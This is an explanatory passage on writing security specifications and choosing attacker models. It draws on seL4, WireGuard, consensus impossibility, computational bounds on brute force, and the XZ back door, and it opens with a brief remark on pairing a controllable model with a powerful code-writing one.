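They also imagine a small, more controllable model that finds out what people want, alongside a powerful model that writes code and proofs. This division would suit Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, because the powerful model could be given only formulas. But the two jobs wouldn't be completely separate. According to *How to solve secure program synthesis*, a property refers to the behaviour of a particular program, so nobody can write it without looking at the program, and so the two models would have to exchange drafts.

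### Specifying against the strongest attacker

When specification writers are uncertain about attackers, the best general approach is to assume that attackers can take any action the interfaces and physics permit, so that the attackers' motives don't matter.

The seL4 team followed this principle by assuming that all partitions conspire, and the researchers who modelled Wi-Fi followed it by letting their attacker do more than the known attack achieves. The principle also removes the temptation to weaken the attacker to make a proof easier.

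Proving a system secure can require giving up useful features. seL4's confidentiality theorem requires builders to switch off nearly all device interrupts, whether or not anybody would use them to pass secrets. Changes made for a proof also may not stop any real attack. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. Dowling and Paterson added a message to it so that they could analyse two of its phases separately with standard techniques. The extra message removes WireGuard's fast, single-round key exchange, and outsiders can't easily tell from the proof whether the original protocol was insecure.

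Some goals are impossible against the strongest attacker. If an attacker cuts every connection between a customer and a server, no program on the server can guarantee that the customer receives an answer to a request.

Agreement also becomes impossible if an attacker controls too many participants. Take 100 participants, of whom 50 in group X prefer value A and 50 in group Y prefer value B. All honest participants should decide on the same value, and if they all prefer the same one, they should choose it. Now compare three situations:

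- Group Y is faulty but behaves exactly as honest participants who prefer B would. Everyone honest prefers A, so X has to decide on A.
- Group X is faulty but behaves exactly as honest participants who prefer A would. By the same reasoning, Y has to decide on B.
- Everyone is honest. X sees what it saw when Y was faulty, and decides on A. Y sees what it saw when X was faulty, and decides on B.

The honest participants disagree in the last situation, so no protocol can meet both requirements when half the participants may be faulty. An attacker with a majority can do at least as much. Faster networks and unforgeable signatures don't help, because the faulty group never delays or forges a message.

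### Choosing a weaker attacker

When a goal is impossible, the specification writer has to give it up or assume a weaker attacker. Von Hippel assumes that every attack ends. He notes that TCP, DCCP and SCTP, three protocols for carrying data across the internet, were never meant to withstand an attacker on the path who drops messages at will. If attacks end, he can still ask whether a connection recovers afterwards. He excludes endless attacks because in most real systems they are impossible, implausible or uninteresting. Whether an attack is possible is a question of physics, but whether it is plausible depends partly on what people will do, since a radio jammer plugged into the mains can run for years if somebody wants it to.

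Sometimes the amount of computation an attack needs is enough to decide whether to rule it out. No short key can protect a long message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, because they can try every key until the message makes sense. Designers therefore assume a limit on computing power. At a billion billion guesses per second, any attacker would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ values of a random 128-bit key.

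Böhme mentions that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA with Shor's algorithm. The assumption that attackers have no such computer may fail one day, but when that might happen is a question for engineers and mathematicians.

Other choices depend on how particular people will behave. Murray and van Oorschot discuss the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, which combines displays from computers at different secrecy levels on one screen. Trusted authors write all its software, and its developers check it only for accidental leaks. A programmer who may make mistakes but won't deliberately send signals through interrupts is a much weaker attacker than seL4's conspiring partitions. If the designers accept this assumption, they could reasonably keep interrupts on, although in 2018 nobody had proved a version of seL4's theorem that would support this choice.

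Böhme counts trust in contributors among the weaknesses that attackers exploit, and cites the attack on XZ, a widely used compression tool. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project until its maintainer trusted them, then hid a back door in a 2024 release. Until then, Jia Tan would have looked like a trusted author. A prover could work out what the compositor guarantees if every author is honest, or if one is hostile, but the compositor's designers would have to decide which theorem to rely on.
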